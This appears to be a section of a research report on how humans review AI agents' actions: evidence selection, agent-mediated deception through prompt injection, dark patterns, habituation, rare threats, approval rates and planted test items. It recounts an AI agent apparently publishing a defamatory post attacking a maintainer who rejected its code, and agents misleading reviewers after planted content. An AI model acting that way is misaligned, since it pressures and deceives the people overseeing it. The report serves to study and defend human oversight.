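A screen that directs a reviewer to evidence has to omit most of the agent's record. In 96 runs of web-browsing agents, Zhang and colleagues found that a reviewer needed only about 3 of every 12 steps to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling and failed attempts.

Useful evidence often exists before anything goes wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs already contained evidence contradicting the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. If software can find the contradiction, showing it to a reviewer would help more than another summary of the run.

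So far software is only moderately good at finding the decisions in an agent's record that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. They gave eight language models only the part of each session before the objection and asked them to identify the decision the user should check. With the plain record, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Grouping the record by activity beforehand and linking each group to its sources raised this to between 37% and 61%.

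The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But Sun and colleagues also found that a model could get better at locating evidence while getting worse at explaining what the decision meant. A product that used such a model to choose what reviewers see would therefore need to keep the full record available to them.

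## Deceptive messages aimed at the reviewer

A reviewer who sees the real action and the steps that led to it can still approve it for a false reason. For example, if a fraudulent invoice has changed Northfield Paper's account number and the reviewer asks the agent about it, the agent's answer may be wrong because of the same invoice. An escalation message may contain only the agent's account of a problem. Social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money, access or information) can therefore reach reviewers through an agent they trust.

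### Prompt injection aimed at a human

Attackers usually use prompt injection to change what an agent does, but they can also use it to change what a person believes or decides. Both attacks start when the attacker plants content in something the agent reads, or tampers with its memory or tools. In the second kind, the agent then misleads the person in its own words, through a summary, a recommendation or a request for a decision. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent-mediated deception.

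An attack can succeed without the agent doing anything forbidden. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants for a manager, and text planted in one application distorts the ranking. A gate that blocks forbidden tool calls does not stop this, because the manager asked for a ranking. The harm occurs when the manager invites the wrong person to an interview. Trusted rendering does not help either, because it covers the pending action and not the agent's claims about the world.

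Li and colleagues contrast this with phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender. A phishing email usually arrives uninvited, and many people have learned to check the sender and the links. An agent's message arrives because the reviewer gave the agent a job. It comes through the expected channel and mentions the right project, and checking the sender doesn't help because the agent really sent it. According to Li and colleagues, the reviewer now mainly asks "Is this done?" instead of "Is this safe?"

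They give three reasons why people might lower their guard with agents. Agents save effort, which encourages automation bias. Their fluent, confident writing makes their suggestions persuasive, and their conversational style leads people to apply the social rules they use with colleagues. All three effects are well known in psychology, but the study had no comparison group that faced ordinary phishing. It therefore measures how often people miss deception by an agent, without showing that they miss it more often than deception by email.

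### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) and recruited 303 participants online. With an agent's help, each participant completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email or booking transport. The researchers had manipulated the agent in every task through the material it read, its memory or one of its tools. The instructions emphasized getting the work done, and participants learned about the manipulation only afterwards.

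Participants then said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. To count as a correct identification, an answer also had to describe what had gone wrong. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
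| Persistent reminder | A small icon and warning with every response from the agent | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A dialog box that appeared with suspicious output and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it | 25.0% |

Correct identification rose from 2.7% with the static notice to 17.2% with the interrupting alert. The static notice did poorly partly because only 24% of participants noticed it.

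The alert improved results, but three-quarters of the responses in that group still reported nothing wrong, even though the dialog box appeared when the output was suspicious. Most real products could not time an alert that well without false alarms.

Problems in the reporting make the exact figures uncertain. The text describes three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but two of the tables give 183, 60 and 60. The published overall rate of 14.1% fits only the second set. If that set is right, the groups were far from balanced, and readers can't tell how participants ended up in them. The percentages also seem to count tasks rather than people, because another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack.

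A more basic limitation is that every task contained a manipulation, so the study has no false-alarm rate. An unsafe approval rate reported without a legitimate approval rate has the same gap. Some of the people who saw frequent warnings may have answered "unsure" only because the warnings made them nervous. However, the large rise in correct identifications suggests that the warnings did more than that, since a nervous guess would rarely describe the right problem. The study also didn't measure what people would have refused, only what they noticed.

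### Easy and difficult checks

The interrupting alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. Li and colleagues give the share of participants who noticed something wrong in four of them:

| Task | Static notice | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering a question from web sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Reviewing and answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

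They attribute the difference to how much work verification takes. Someone who receives an alert about a cover letter can reread one page, and someone with a doubtful search result can open the source. Checking a travel comparison means looking up the prices again elsewhere, and checking an agent's work in a mailbox means going through several messages. An alert interrupts people in all these cases, but with the travel comparison and the mailbox it also leaves them with a tedious job and no obvious place to start.

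This explanation fits the results, but Li and colleagues arrived at it afterwards and did not vary the effort of checking within a single task. Other differences between the tasks, such as how visible the manipulation was on the page, could have produced the same pattern. The samples are also small. If 60 people saw the alert and each did one of three sets of tasks, about 20 did each task, and 15% of 20 is three people.

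Even so, the explanation fits the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where most participants who missed a defect had checked the code but had not tested the relevant risk. The explanation also suggests that an alert on an approval screen should come with what the reviewer needs to resolve it. If trusted software flags a changed bank account, the same screen could show the account number from the company's supplier records, so that the reviewer can compare the two numbers instead of investigating.

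### How warnings can raise trust

Many participants trusted AI more after a study in which an agent had deceived them three times. The increase was most noticeable among people who had seen reminders or alerts but had not noticed an attack. One of them, an IT professional, said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety."

This reaction makes some sense because a warning is evidence that somebody built a safety system, and a person who has seen the system work may assume it catches whatever matters. The person then treats output without a warning as checked and approved. The person is wrong to assume this coverage, because an alert for one kind of problem doesn't show that the system can detect others.

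Participants' opinions of the alert are misleading for a related reason. Li and colleagues report that people in the alert group found the experience pleasant, and conclude that users value a certain amount of interruption. But participants in that group who had noticed an attack rated the experience 3.96 out of 5, while those who had noticed nothing, and whom the alert had therefore failed to help, rated it 4.59. A company that chose its warnings by user satisfaction could easily pick a less effective one.

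Stating the scope of each check next to its result could limit this effect. For example, a screen could show that software has compared the account number with the supplier records but has not checked the invoice itself. HAT-Lab did not test such warnings, and people may ignore the part about what was not checked.

### Confidence and expertise

Before the experiment, 97% of participants at least moderately trusted AI systems to complete tasks accurately, and about three-quarters were confident that they could spot problems. Participants with high confidence noticed something wrong about as often (8.0% of cases) as those with lower confidence (8.9%). How often participants said they usually double-checked an AI's work made no difference either. One participant explained that when checking, they looked for simple syntax errors and trusted the AI with the logic.

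Trust during the task was a much better predictor. Participants who had little trust in a particular output noticed something wrong 23% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that a questioning attitude protects people. However, participants rated their trust and reported anything unusual in the same questionnaire after the task, so noticing a strange result may have caused the low trust.

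Li and colleagues' conclusion that people recognize a risky task but do not act more safely has a similar weakness. Participants rated the manipulation in the medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But the severity question in the sample questionnaire reveals the manipulation. If the medical questionnaire did the same, the rating shows what participants thought after learning of the attack, not what they knew while working.

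People with advanced technical expertise noticed the deception slightly less often than other participants with every kind of warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the static notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on whether the output is good and assume the agent produced it honestly.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The expert groups contained between 21 and 69 people, and the paper reports no significance test for these differences. The researchers also gave the coding and medicine tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so experts and other participants faced different mixes of manipulations. The safest reading is that technical expertise gave no visible protection, so a company should not exempt senior engineers from the checks it requires of everyone else.

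### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Reviewers can also be misled by deception that was not aimed at them. Many websites use dark patterns, interface designs that push visitors towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as sharing more data than necessary. When an agent uses such a site on someone's behalf, the person supervising it has to notice the manipulation second-hand.

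Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 22 people and 16 imitation websites, each with one dark pattern. Every participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched recordings of the agent, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

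Supervision generally helped. Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (Tang and colleagues write that 14 tasks improved, but that includes the four ties.) With only about 11 people in each condition per task, the result for any single task could easily be due to chance.

People also noticed the manipulation less often when supervising the agent. They reported noticing nothing in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected and had not seen the alternatives. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made a choice, and eight said they missed actions because they were switching between the two panels.

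Avoidance could rise while awareness fell because participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so escaped the manipulation without identifying it. Operator's own caution also explains some of the avoidance. It was the most cautious of the six agents that Tang and colleagues tested, and without a supervisor it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and paused to ask for confirmation at the other five.

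Those five cases are the most relevant to the review channel because they are the ones in which the agent handed the decision to a person. Supervisors avoided the manipulation about 80% of the time in two of the cases, 50% in one, and 33% and 25% in the other two. In four of the five, they did better than people working alone. The agent's caution helped little when the reviewer did not see what was wrong with the page. Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation request show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious elements it found. A trusted recorder could supply the first two, but the third depends on the agent's judgment.

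The study used recordings, invented personal details and purchases that cost participants nothing. These conditions may have made it easier for participants to let the agent continue or to give up on a task than it would be in real use, where people who stop an agent have to do the work themselves.

### What phishing training achieves

Organizations often train staff to deal with deception, and Li and colleagues propose something similar. They describe HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" in which people can experience an attack safely. In the reminder and alert groups, more than 90% of the participants who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious with agents in future.

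Researchers have studied the training of email users for much longer. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The organization sent them simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds in 2023. Each employee was randomly assigned to a control group or to one of four training groups. Employees who clicked on a link saw their group's training page, or only an error message if they were in the control group.

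Training helped only slightly, with the trained groups clicking on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the type of email and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the effect is probably real. It is much smaller than the effect of the email itself, since the least successful message fooled 1.8% of recipients and the most successful fooled 30.8%.

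Several other results help to explain why training did so little:

- Only people who clicked received any training that month, yet 56% of all employees clicked at least once during the study.
- More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.
- Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

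People who completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who received one but did not finish it. This could mean that good training works when people pay attention, or that careful people are more likely to finish a lesson. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because they found no benefit among people who completed a static page. That argument is reasonable, but an interactive lesson takes more effort, so different kinds of people may finish the two formats.

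Earlier field experiments also found little or no benefit from training. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues in which trained people clicked more often than untrained ones. A later, smaller study by Lain's group found modest gains from training, but emails that only warned of consequences worked equally well. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff.

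The 90% figure from HAT-Lab is weak evidence compared with these trials. It measures what people intended to do just after learning that an agent had deceived them, and nobody checked how they behaved a month later. It also leaves out the people who missed the attacks, who were most of the participants and arguably needed the lesson most. The simulator might still work better than a training page, because it puts everyone through an attack and holds their attention for about 40 minutes. To find out, researchers would need a control group and a later test with both harmful and harmless requests.

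Click rates in the hospital trial varied so much between emails that a drop from one month to the next may only mean the second email was less convincing. Companies that test their own reviewers with simulated requests from an agent would face the same problem.

### Pressure on software maintainers

Someone can also influence a reviewer without deception, by making it unpleasant to refuse or delay. Volunteer software maintainers, who decide which proposed changes go into a shared program, have faced this pressure in public, so their cases are unusually well documented.

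Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the project. In 2022, people posting on its public mailing list complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over some of the work. A contributor called Jia Tan, who had been submitting useful changes, then became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, that account released versions of XZ Utils with a backdoor, a hidden means of access for an attacker. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor that March while looking into unusually slow logins, before the affected versions had reached most Linux systems.

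Many security researchers suspect that the people who complained were working with Jia Tan, but nobody has publicly proved who controlled any of the accounts, and no evidence points to an AI agent. The case is still instructive because the complaints made a tired volunteer's slowness look like a failure without making any false technical claim that a better display could have corrected. The obvious remedy was to share authority with someone helpful. That made the attacker a reviewer, who no longer had to get changes past the original one.

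In February 2026 an AI agent appeared to put direct pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, who describes the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Programmers download matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts, about 130 million times a month. Because of a flood of poor AI-written code, the project requires a human contributor who understands each change. When Shambaugh closed a request from an agent called MJ Rathbun, a long post appeared on the agent's website. It attacked Shambaugh's character and motives, mixing real details from the internet with invented ones.

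The basic events are not in serious doubt, since the request and the response were public and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described them independently on 12 February. How far the agent acted on its own is harder to establish. According to its activity records, the agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours without a break. It published the post eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that software was running the account, but acknowledges that it doesn't show whether a person ordered the attack.

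The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator claimed to have neither requested the post nor read it before publication. The agent's instructions were to hold strong opinions and not back down, and the operator left it running for six days after the post appeared. Shambaugh believes this account, but outsiders cannot check it, and the anonymous operator has a reason to play down their own role.

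Some coverage was more sceptical. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It also reports that the technology site Ars Technica withdrew its own article on the case because it contained invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, which the site admitted an AI tool had produced.

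It matters less for review whether an agent attacked a reviewer without instructions or a person used one to do so anonymously and with little effort. The project never accepted the code, so the pressure failed. But Shambaugh estimates, from his own impression and not a survey, that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read the agent's post but not the full discussion. A less experienced volunteer might have given in or quietly stopped reviewing.

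None of the technical defences described so far would have helped Shambaugh, because the attack took place outside the review channel. A written policy did help, because the refusal followed a rule the whole project had adopted rather than one person's taste. Companies can offer similar protection by recording refusals internally under the reviewer's name but sending them to the agent under a team's name. Attempts to bribe or coerce a reviewer in private call for other measures, such as a second approver.

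### Defences that do not rely on suspicion

These studies suggest that asking reviewers to be more suspicious will achieve little. Defences that change what a reviewer has to do are more promising. No study described here has tested the three defences below with reviewers of AI agents, so the case for them rests on how the failures occurred.

#### Confirmation through a separate, known contact route

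Some claims, such as a supplier's change of bank, can't be verified on any screen. For these, the reviewer should contact the person concerned through a route the agent did not provide. If the agent reports that Northfield Paper has a new account, the reviewer phones Northfield on the number in the company's own supplier records, because a number from the invoice or the agent's message may belong to the attacker.

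This check works only if the agent cannot edit the records. The check must also be quick, because the alert helped little in HAT-Lab's more laborious tasks. Trusted software could show the stored number beside the request so the reviewer does not have to search for it. A phone call takes minutes and an approval takes seconds, so companies would have to reserve calls for a few kinds of request, such as new payees, changed bank details and wider access rights.

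Similarly, when an agent says that a colleague has already agreed, the reviewer should look for the colleague's own approval in the system or ask the colleague directly. The agent's report doesn't prove that the colleague agreed, even if the agent believes it.

#### No penalty for delay

Urgency helps an attacker because checking takes time. A reviewer who knows that waiting is acceptable has time to check. Waiting should therefore be the safe choice, and the system should block the action if the request expires. Managers should not rank reviewers by speed or by the number of requests they clear, and a reviewer who holds up a request in good faith should not have to justify the delay to the person who wants the action.

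The manipulative-website study gives this some support. Its participants often protected themselves by stopping when something looked odd, well before they could say what was wrong. A screen that requires a detailed reason for every refusal would discourage this behaviour, while an option to pause the request and ask for help would allow it.

Delay can also do harm. An agent handling a security incident or a failing server may need an answer within minutes, and an attacker could exploit slow review to stall legitimate work. Companies can agree in advance which emergencies justify a faster route, who may declare them, and which limited, reversible actions the route permits. An agent's message should not be enough to open that route.

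#### Sender labels the agent cannot write

An agent's message may combine its own words, a quotation from a website and a sentence it attributes to the finance manager. On the reviewer's screen, all of this can look like one trustworthy text. Software outside the agent's control should therefore label the source of each part. A sentence should carry the finance manager's name only if it came from the manager's own account. Everything the agent wrote, including its paraphrases of the manager, should carry the agent's label.

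Paraphrase is the difficult part because software cannot reliably separate the agent's own ideas from an attacker's ideas that the agent reworded. The system should therefore label the whole passage as unverified text from the agent and link to the documents the agent had read. The reviewer may still not know which document caused the problem, but an outsider's claim will not appear under a colleague's name.

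The agent must also be unable to imitate system messages, so escalation messages need the same trusted path as approval cards and the same marked box for the agent's words. A company can make it a rule that no genuine agent message will include a request to reply with a password or access code, and provide a separate page for the rare cases when a task needs new credentials.

A label shows who wrote something but not whether it is true. Its effect may also be modest, since HAT-Lab participants who saw the persistent reminder still usually noticed nothing wrong. Reviewers are likely to get used to any label that always looks the same and pay less attention to it. Labels would probably help most when they change, for example when a request that normally relies on the company's own records relies instead on an outside email.

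## How repetition and rare threats weaken scrutiny

Reviewers can miss a harmful request even when nobody tries to mislead or pressure them. They may hardly read a request that looks like the several hundred harmless ones before it. One cause is habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt that a person has seen many times. Harmful requests are also usually rare, which makes people worse at spotting them, and a reviewer with a long queue has little time for each request.

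### Habituation to repeated warnings

When people see something again, the brain automatically compares it with a memory of earlier encounters and responds less if the two match. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings and found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure.

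In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether habituation also changes what people do. For three weeks, 102 students installed and rated three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and had to pass a quiz on these before they started.

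At first, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, they refused 55% if the warning always looked the same and 76% if its appearance kept changing.

This is strong evidence because the right answer never changed. The students may also have relaxed because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, but that was equally true for both kinds of warning, so it can't explain the gap between them. Students were more likely to refuse a risky app after at least a day without warnings, but the increase was too small to stop the overall decline.

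Constantly changing the look of an approval prompt could make forged prompts harder to recognize, because reviewers would expect changes. A fixed layout that changes only for unusual requests, like the sender labels discussed earlier, might keep some of the benefit of variation. Vance and colleagues did not test this.

An agent's good record can also reduce scrutiny. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their coding experiment, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing, so they are poorly prepared when they have to step in.

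### Browser warnings that people heed and ignore

Some warnings remain useful despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Some warned of phishing sites or sites that spread malware. Others, known as SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify a website's identity.

| Warning | Share of warnings that people bypassed |
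|---|---|
| Malicious software or phishing, Firefox | About 10% |
| Phishing, Chrome | 18.0% |
| Malicious software, Chrome | 23.2% |
| Unverified identity, Firefox | 33.0% |
| Unverified identity, Chrome | 70.2% |

The warnings about dangerous sites were almost always right, but identity warnings often came from harmless mistakes in a website's configuration, so people may have learned which warnings to take seriously. The warnings also differed in wording and design, and Firefox could remember an exception for a site while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit.

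People bypassed Chrome's most common identity warning 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired-certificate warnings, which were about a third as common. They bypassed the most common warning within 1.7 seconds in 49% of cases, but took 2.7 seconds to reach a similar share for expired certificates.

Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, which is plausible but hard to prove from field data. The most common error may instead have occurred on sites people had good reason to trust. Akhawe and Felt reply that the type of error made little difference in Firefox, but those figures cover only people who had already started to bypass the warning.

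Their data also cast doubt on two common design ideas, adding extra clicks and putting details behind a link. Chrome's warnings about dangerous sites took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. People opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. A second "Are you sure?" button on an approval prompt may therefore achieve little, and details that matter to the decision should appear in the prompt itself.

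*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports that improved designs had led more people to heed browser warnings, although many still did not understand them.

### Why people miss rare threats

Psychologists study rare threats with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

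*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how rare targets affect both search and decision-making. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and conclude sooner that nothing is there. They also become more reluctant to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more real targets. This reluctance is understandable, because nearly every image contains no target.

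Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, who look for very rare targets. Cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The rate of targets in airport baggage is also well below 1%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

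Reviewing approval prompts is a different task from searching X-rays, but the two are similar in that one answer, here "approve", is nearly always right. If the effect carries over, experiments with many harmful requests overstate how vigilant reviewers are at work. Half of the requests in the ledger study by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, so the unsafe approval rate of 55% with a conventional prompt could be higher in a real workplace. The legitimate approval rate could also be higher, because reviewers would refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

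Anthropic ran a test closer to real conditions, in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

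The decline is consistent with both habituation and rarity, but it may have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned how late the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the late group may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. Still, testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, a rate probably too high for these weaknesses to explain most of it.

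People did much better in a browser game in which they expected threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs of a game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a reviewer would normally face, and players knew the game was testing them. Even so, only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

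### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company later reported a figure of 97%. The approval rate depends mainly on how many requests should be approved. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%. A high rate alone therefore cannot show that many people approve by reflex, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do.

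Suppose a reviewer of those 1,000 requests has the rates measured for the conventional prompt in the ledger study, 55% for harmful requests and 91.7% for harmless ones. The expected results are:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.75 | 2.25 | 5 |
| Harmless | 912.4 | 82.6 | 995 |
| Total | 915.2 | 84.8 | 1,000 |

This reviewer approves 91.5% of all requests, close to Anthropic's figure, and lets through more than half of the harmful ones. But a reviewer who refused all 5 harmful requests and 65 harmless ones would approve 93%. Similar overall rates can therefore come from a reviewer who misses most threats or one who catches them all.

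The table also shows how discouraging the work can be. Only about 2 of about 85 refusals stop something harmful. The other 83 hold up legitimate work, and the people waiting for it may complain. A reviewer who learns from these complaints will refuse less often, and so will probably catch fewer harmful requests.

A better screen makes little difference when threats are so rare. With the ledger's rates, 24.2% and 85.8%, the reviewer would refuse about 145 requests, of which about 4 would be harmful. The reviewer would stop one or two more harmful requests but mistakenly refuse nearly 60 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful action would do.

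A record of approvals is also weak evidence of what people want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' permission requests. How closely participants checked requests depended on factors such as their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. The researchers conclude that products should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A tool that turned such approvals into a standing rule could keep allowing actions that a reviewer had approved only because they were tired.

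### Seven months of code review

Researchers have found signs of declining scrutiny in real work too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests in public software projects over seven months of 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 such requests.

Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Individual approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest. The researchers also divided the reviews into ten equal groups by the reviewer's experience with agents' code to see the trend in more detail.

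| Measure | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that ended in approval | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments on specific lines thus fell by 22%. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to be those who commented less.

Greater leniency toward everyone cannot explain the trend, because reviewers became less likely to approve human-written code. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's code, 30.7% against 37.8%. By June they approved agents' code about 10 percentage points more often, and approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%. The comparison is only between whole groups, however, because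 too few individuals had reviewed enough of both kinds of code in both periods.

The more serious rival explanation is that the agents improved. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and developers may also have learned which tasks to give them. Approving better code more often would be sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they looked for indirect evidence:

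- **Size.** The median pull request did not get smaller, so agents were not simply proposing shorter changes. But a change of the same size can be better written.
- **Experience.** A reviewer's growing experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. But each person's experience grew as time passed, which makes the two hard to separate, especially as the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.
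- **Comments.** Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But good code gives reviewers less to comment on, and it makes sense to inspect a reliable source less closely.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but accept that they cannot prove it. The data show that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that reviewers let more defects through. To test that, researchers would need pull requests with known defects, spread over a reviewer's first months with an agent.

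### When requests arrive faster than decisions

In the pull-request study, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers were writing less, so they were probably not spending the extra hours reading. Yu and colleagues suggest that many requests were waiting in a growing backlog, although the study could not separate waiting time from reading time.

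A backlog forms whenever requests arrive faster than reviewers can decide. At 33 seconds per decision, roughly the median with the ledger, one person can handle

3,600 ÷ 33 ≈ 109 requests an hour.

If 150 requests arrive each hour, the queue grows by 41 an hour. After an eight-hour day, about 330 are waiting, which is three more hours of work. To keep up, the reviewer would have to decide each request in 24 seconds. The conventional prompt was fast enough for that, but it led to more unsafe approvals.

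Even 109 an hour is optimistic, because it leaves no time for breaks and a few difficult requests can push the average review time well above the median. Requests also tend to arrive in bursts, so a reviewer with barely enough capacity on average will still have queues at busy times. A company that plans to use all of its reviewers' time therefore has no spare capacity for a malfunctioning agent or a deliberate flood of requests.

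People often respond to overload by turning review off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, for example by deleting documents or leaking passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems.

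These counts do not measure how often review fails, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a prompt that worked, and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that had not demonstrably caused harm. In most of the 105 reports, users needed fewer prompts. A clearer prompt alone would not have helped, because they would not have seen it.

### Planted test items

A company whose reviewers rarely see a real threat has little evidence of whether they would catch one. Airport security has the same problem, and screening systems address it by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The system then notifies the screener that the item was a test.

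A company could do something similar with agents' requests. Software outside the agent's control would add requests whose correct answers are known, record the reviewers' decisions, and keep the planted actions from running. Some planted requests should be harmless, so that the company can measure how often reviewers approve harmful requests and how often they approve harmless ones. All planted requests should use invented data, and reviewers should know that the company runs such tests.

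The results need careful interpretation because the numbers are small. Suppose reviewers catch all 60 harmful test items in a year. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of catching all 60 is

(1 − p)^60.

With no misses among 60 items, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still about 5%, because a true miss rate of about 4.9% would produce that result 5% of the time. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of items approximates this bound. With one miss among the 60, the bound rises to about 8%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 items without a miss.

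If one request in 100 is a harmful test item, one reviewer has to check 6,000 requests to see 60 of them, which takes about 55 hours at 33 seconds per request. Pooling several reviewers' results is faster but can hide a reviewer who misses many of the harmful items. The bound also applies only to threats like those in the test. An attacker can try something the test designers did not think of, and reviewers may learn to recognize planted items by their style.

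Planted items are better established as a way to measure vigilance than as a way to improve it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues that tested several remedies for missed rare targets, such as making people respond more slowly or having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

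A few planted test items may not be enough, because threats remain rare even after they are added. If a company adds 10 harmful test items to 1,000 real requests, 5 of them harmful, the share of harmful requests rises only from 0.5% to 1.5%. Bursts of test items could make threats common for a few minutes, but they would take reviewers' time away from real requests, and nobody has shown how long the benefit would last for reviewers of agents.

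In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure seemed to sharpen participants' attention only briefly. Overall, they caught 39% of hidden defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards. A test item that a reviewer misses might have a similarly brief effect.

### Rotation and audits of long approval runs

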